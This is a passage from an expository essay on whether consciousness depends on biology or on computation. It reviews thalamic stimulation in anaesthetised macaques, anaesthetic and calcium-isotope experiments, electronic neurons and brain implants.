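In *Thalamus Modulates Consciousness via Layer-Specific Control of Cortex*, Redinbaugh and colleagues (2020) continuously anaesthetised two macaques and stimulated the central lateral thalamus, a small region deep in the brain with connections to much of the cortex. When they delivered 50 pulses per second at the right spot, the monkeys opened their eyes and moved their faces and limbs. The monkeys became unresponsive again when the stimulation stopped. Other frequencies and nearby locations worked less well. Tasserie and colleagues (2022) also roused anaesthetised macaques by stimulating the central thalamus, and found that the animals' brains again responded to changes in the pattern of a series of sounds.

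The change was at the neural level, in one circuit. The supply of anaesthetic stayed constant, so a falling dose can't explain why the monkeys woke. But the brain's wider activity also changed. Redinbaugh and colleagues recorded the cortex returning to a pattern more like wakefulness, particularly in its deep layers and in the signals between layers.

This is good evidence that the thalamus makes a difference to arousal, but it has the limitation Miller describes. The thalamus might be part of what constitutes consciousness, or it might switch on cortical activity that constitutes it. The experiment also can't show whether the cells or the computation matters, because the stimulation changed both. A functionalist can say the stimulation restored the right pattern of processing, and a defender of biology can say it restored the right biological rhythms.

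### Whether any experiment held the computation constant

None of these experiments showed that the brain's computations stayed the same while consciousness changed. When a drug or an electrode changes what an animal does, it has changed the processes that control behaviour. The experimenter may have acted on a molecule, but the effect has spread to higher levels by the time she can observe it. Positive results in real animals therefore involve changes at several levels at once.

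To isolate the lower level, researchers would have to record the relevant computation before and after the change and show that it stayed the same. They can sometimes do this for a small part of the brain's activity. The review of cellular mechanisms describes experiments in which anaesthetics suppressed calcium signals in mouse astrocytes, while touching the whiskers still produced a measurable response in the neurons. These results don't establish that the neurons' processing survived while some other biological process stopped along with consciousness. The measured response may not have been normal, and the response to a whisker touch is a tiny part of what a waking brain computes. Functionalists would expect the important changes to be elsewhere, such as in communication between distant regions.

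Changing the calcium isotope is the most plausible case of a change that didn't affect the computation, because the mice behaved the same and chemistry gives no reason to expect a difference in their neurons. But the researchers relied on what they knew about isotopes and on how deeply the mice were anaesthetised to infer that the computation was unchanged. The experiment also tested only one property of one kind of atom, so it doesn't show whether a brain could work without calcium, let alone without neurons.

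### How far artificial neurons have replaced real ones

Prinz's silicon test requires devices that could take over from neurons in a working brain. Engineers have built devices that imitate single neurons well in some respects. In *Optimal solid state neurons*, Abu-Hassan and colleagues (2019) fitted electronic circuits to recordings from rat neurons involved in memory and breathing. The circuits responded almost exactly as the neurons did to the same electrical currents. A replacement would have to do more, because neurons also respond to many chemicals and change with use, as Cao points out. The silver-ion device from the University of Southern California imitates a neuron's physics more closely, but its makers haven't used it to replace a neuron in a brain.

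In *Interacting biological and electronic neurons generate realistic oscillatory rhythms* (2000), Szűcs and colleagues connected an electronic neuron to living cells from the small nerve circuit that produces the rhythm of part of a lobster's stomach. They first isolated some of the circuit's cells, whose normal rhythm broke down. When the electronic neuron exchanged signals with these cells, the mixed circuit recovered the rhythm.

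This is a small version of the swap that Prinz imagined. The researchers made one part from a different material, and the whole still produced the same pattern of activity. Their result suggests that the rhythm doesn't require every part to be a living cell, just as the adding machine didn't require relays. But the experiment involved only a few cells that control a stomach, so there was no conscious behaviour to test.

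Two kinds of device used in human patients assist the brain's own neurons rather than replace them. A cochlear implant bypasses damaged sensory cells in the ear and stimulates the auditory nerve, so the patient still hears with her own brain. An experimental memory implant records signals in one part of the hippocampus, predicts the signals that another part should produce, and delivers matching electrical pulses. Hampson and colleagues reported in 2018 that it improved patients' memory by about a third.

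Nobody has replaced the neurons that support a person's experience of colour or pain with artificial ones while keeping the rest of the brain working normally. Even Schneider's more modest test, in which a volunteer tries out a chip in one small region, would need a device that could exchange the right signals with thousands or millions of living cells and adapt as those cells changed.
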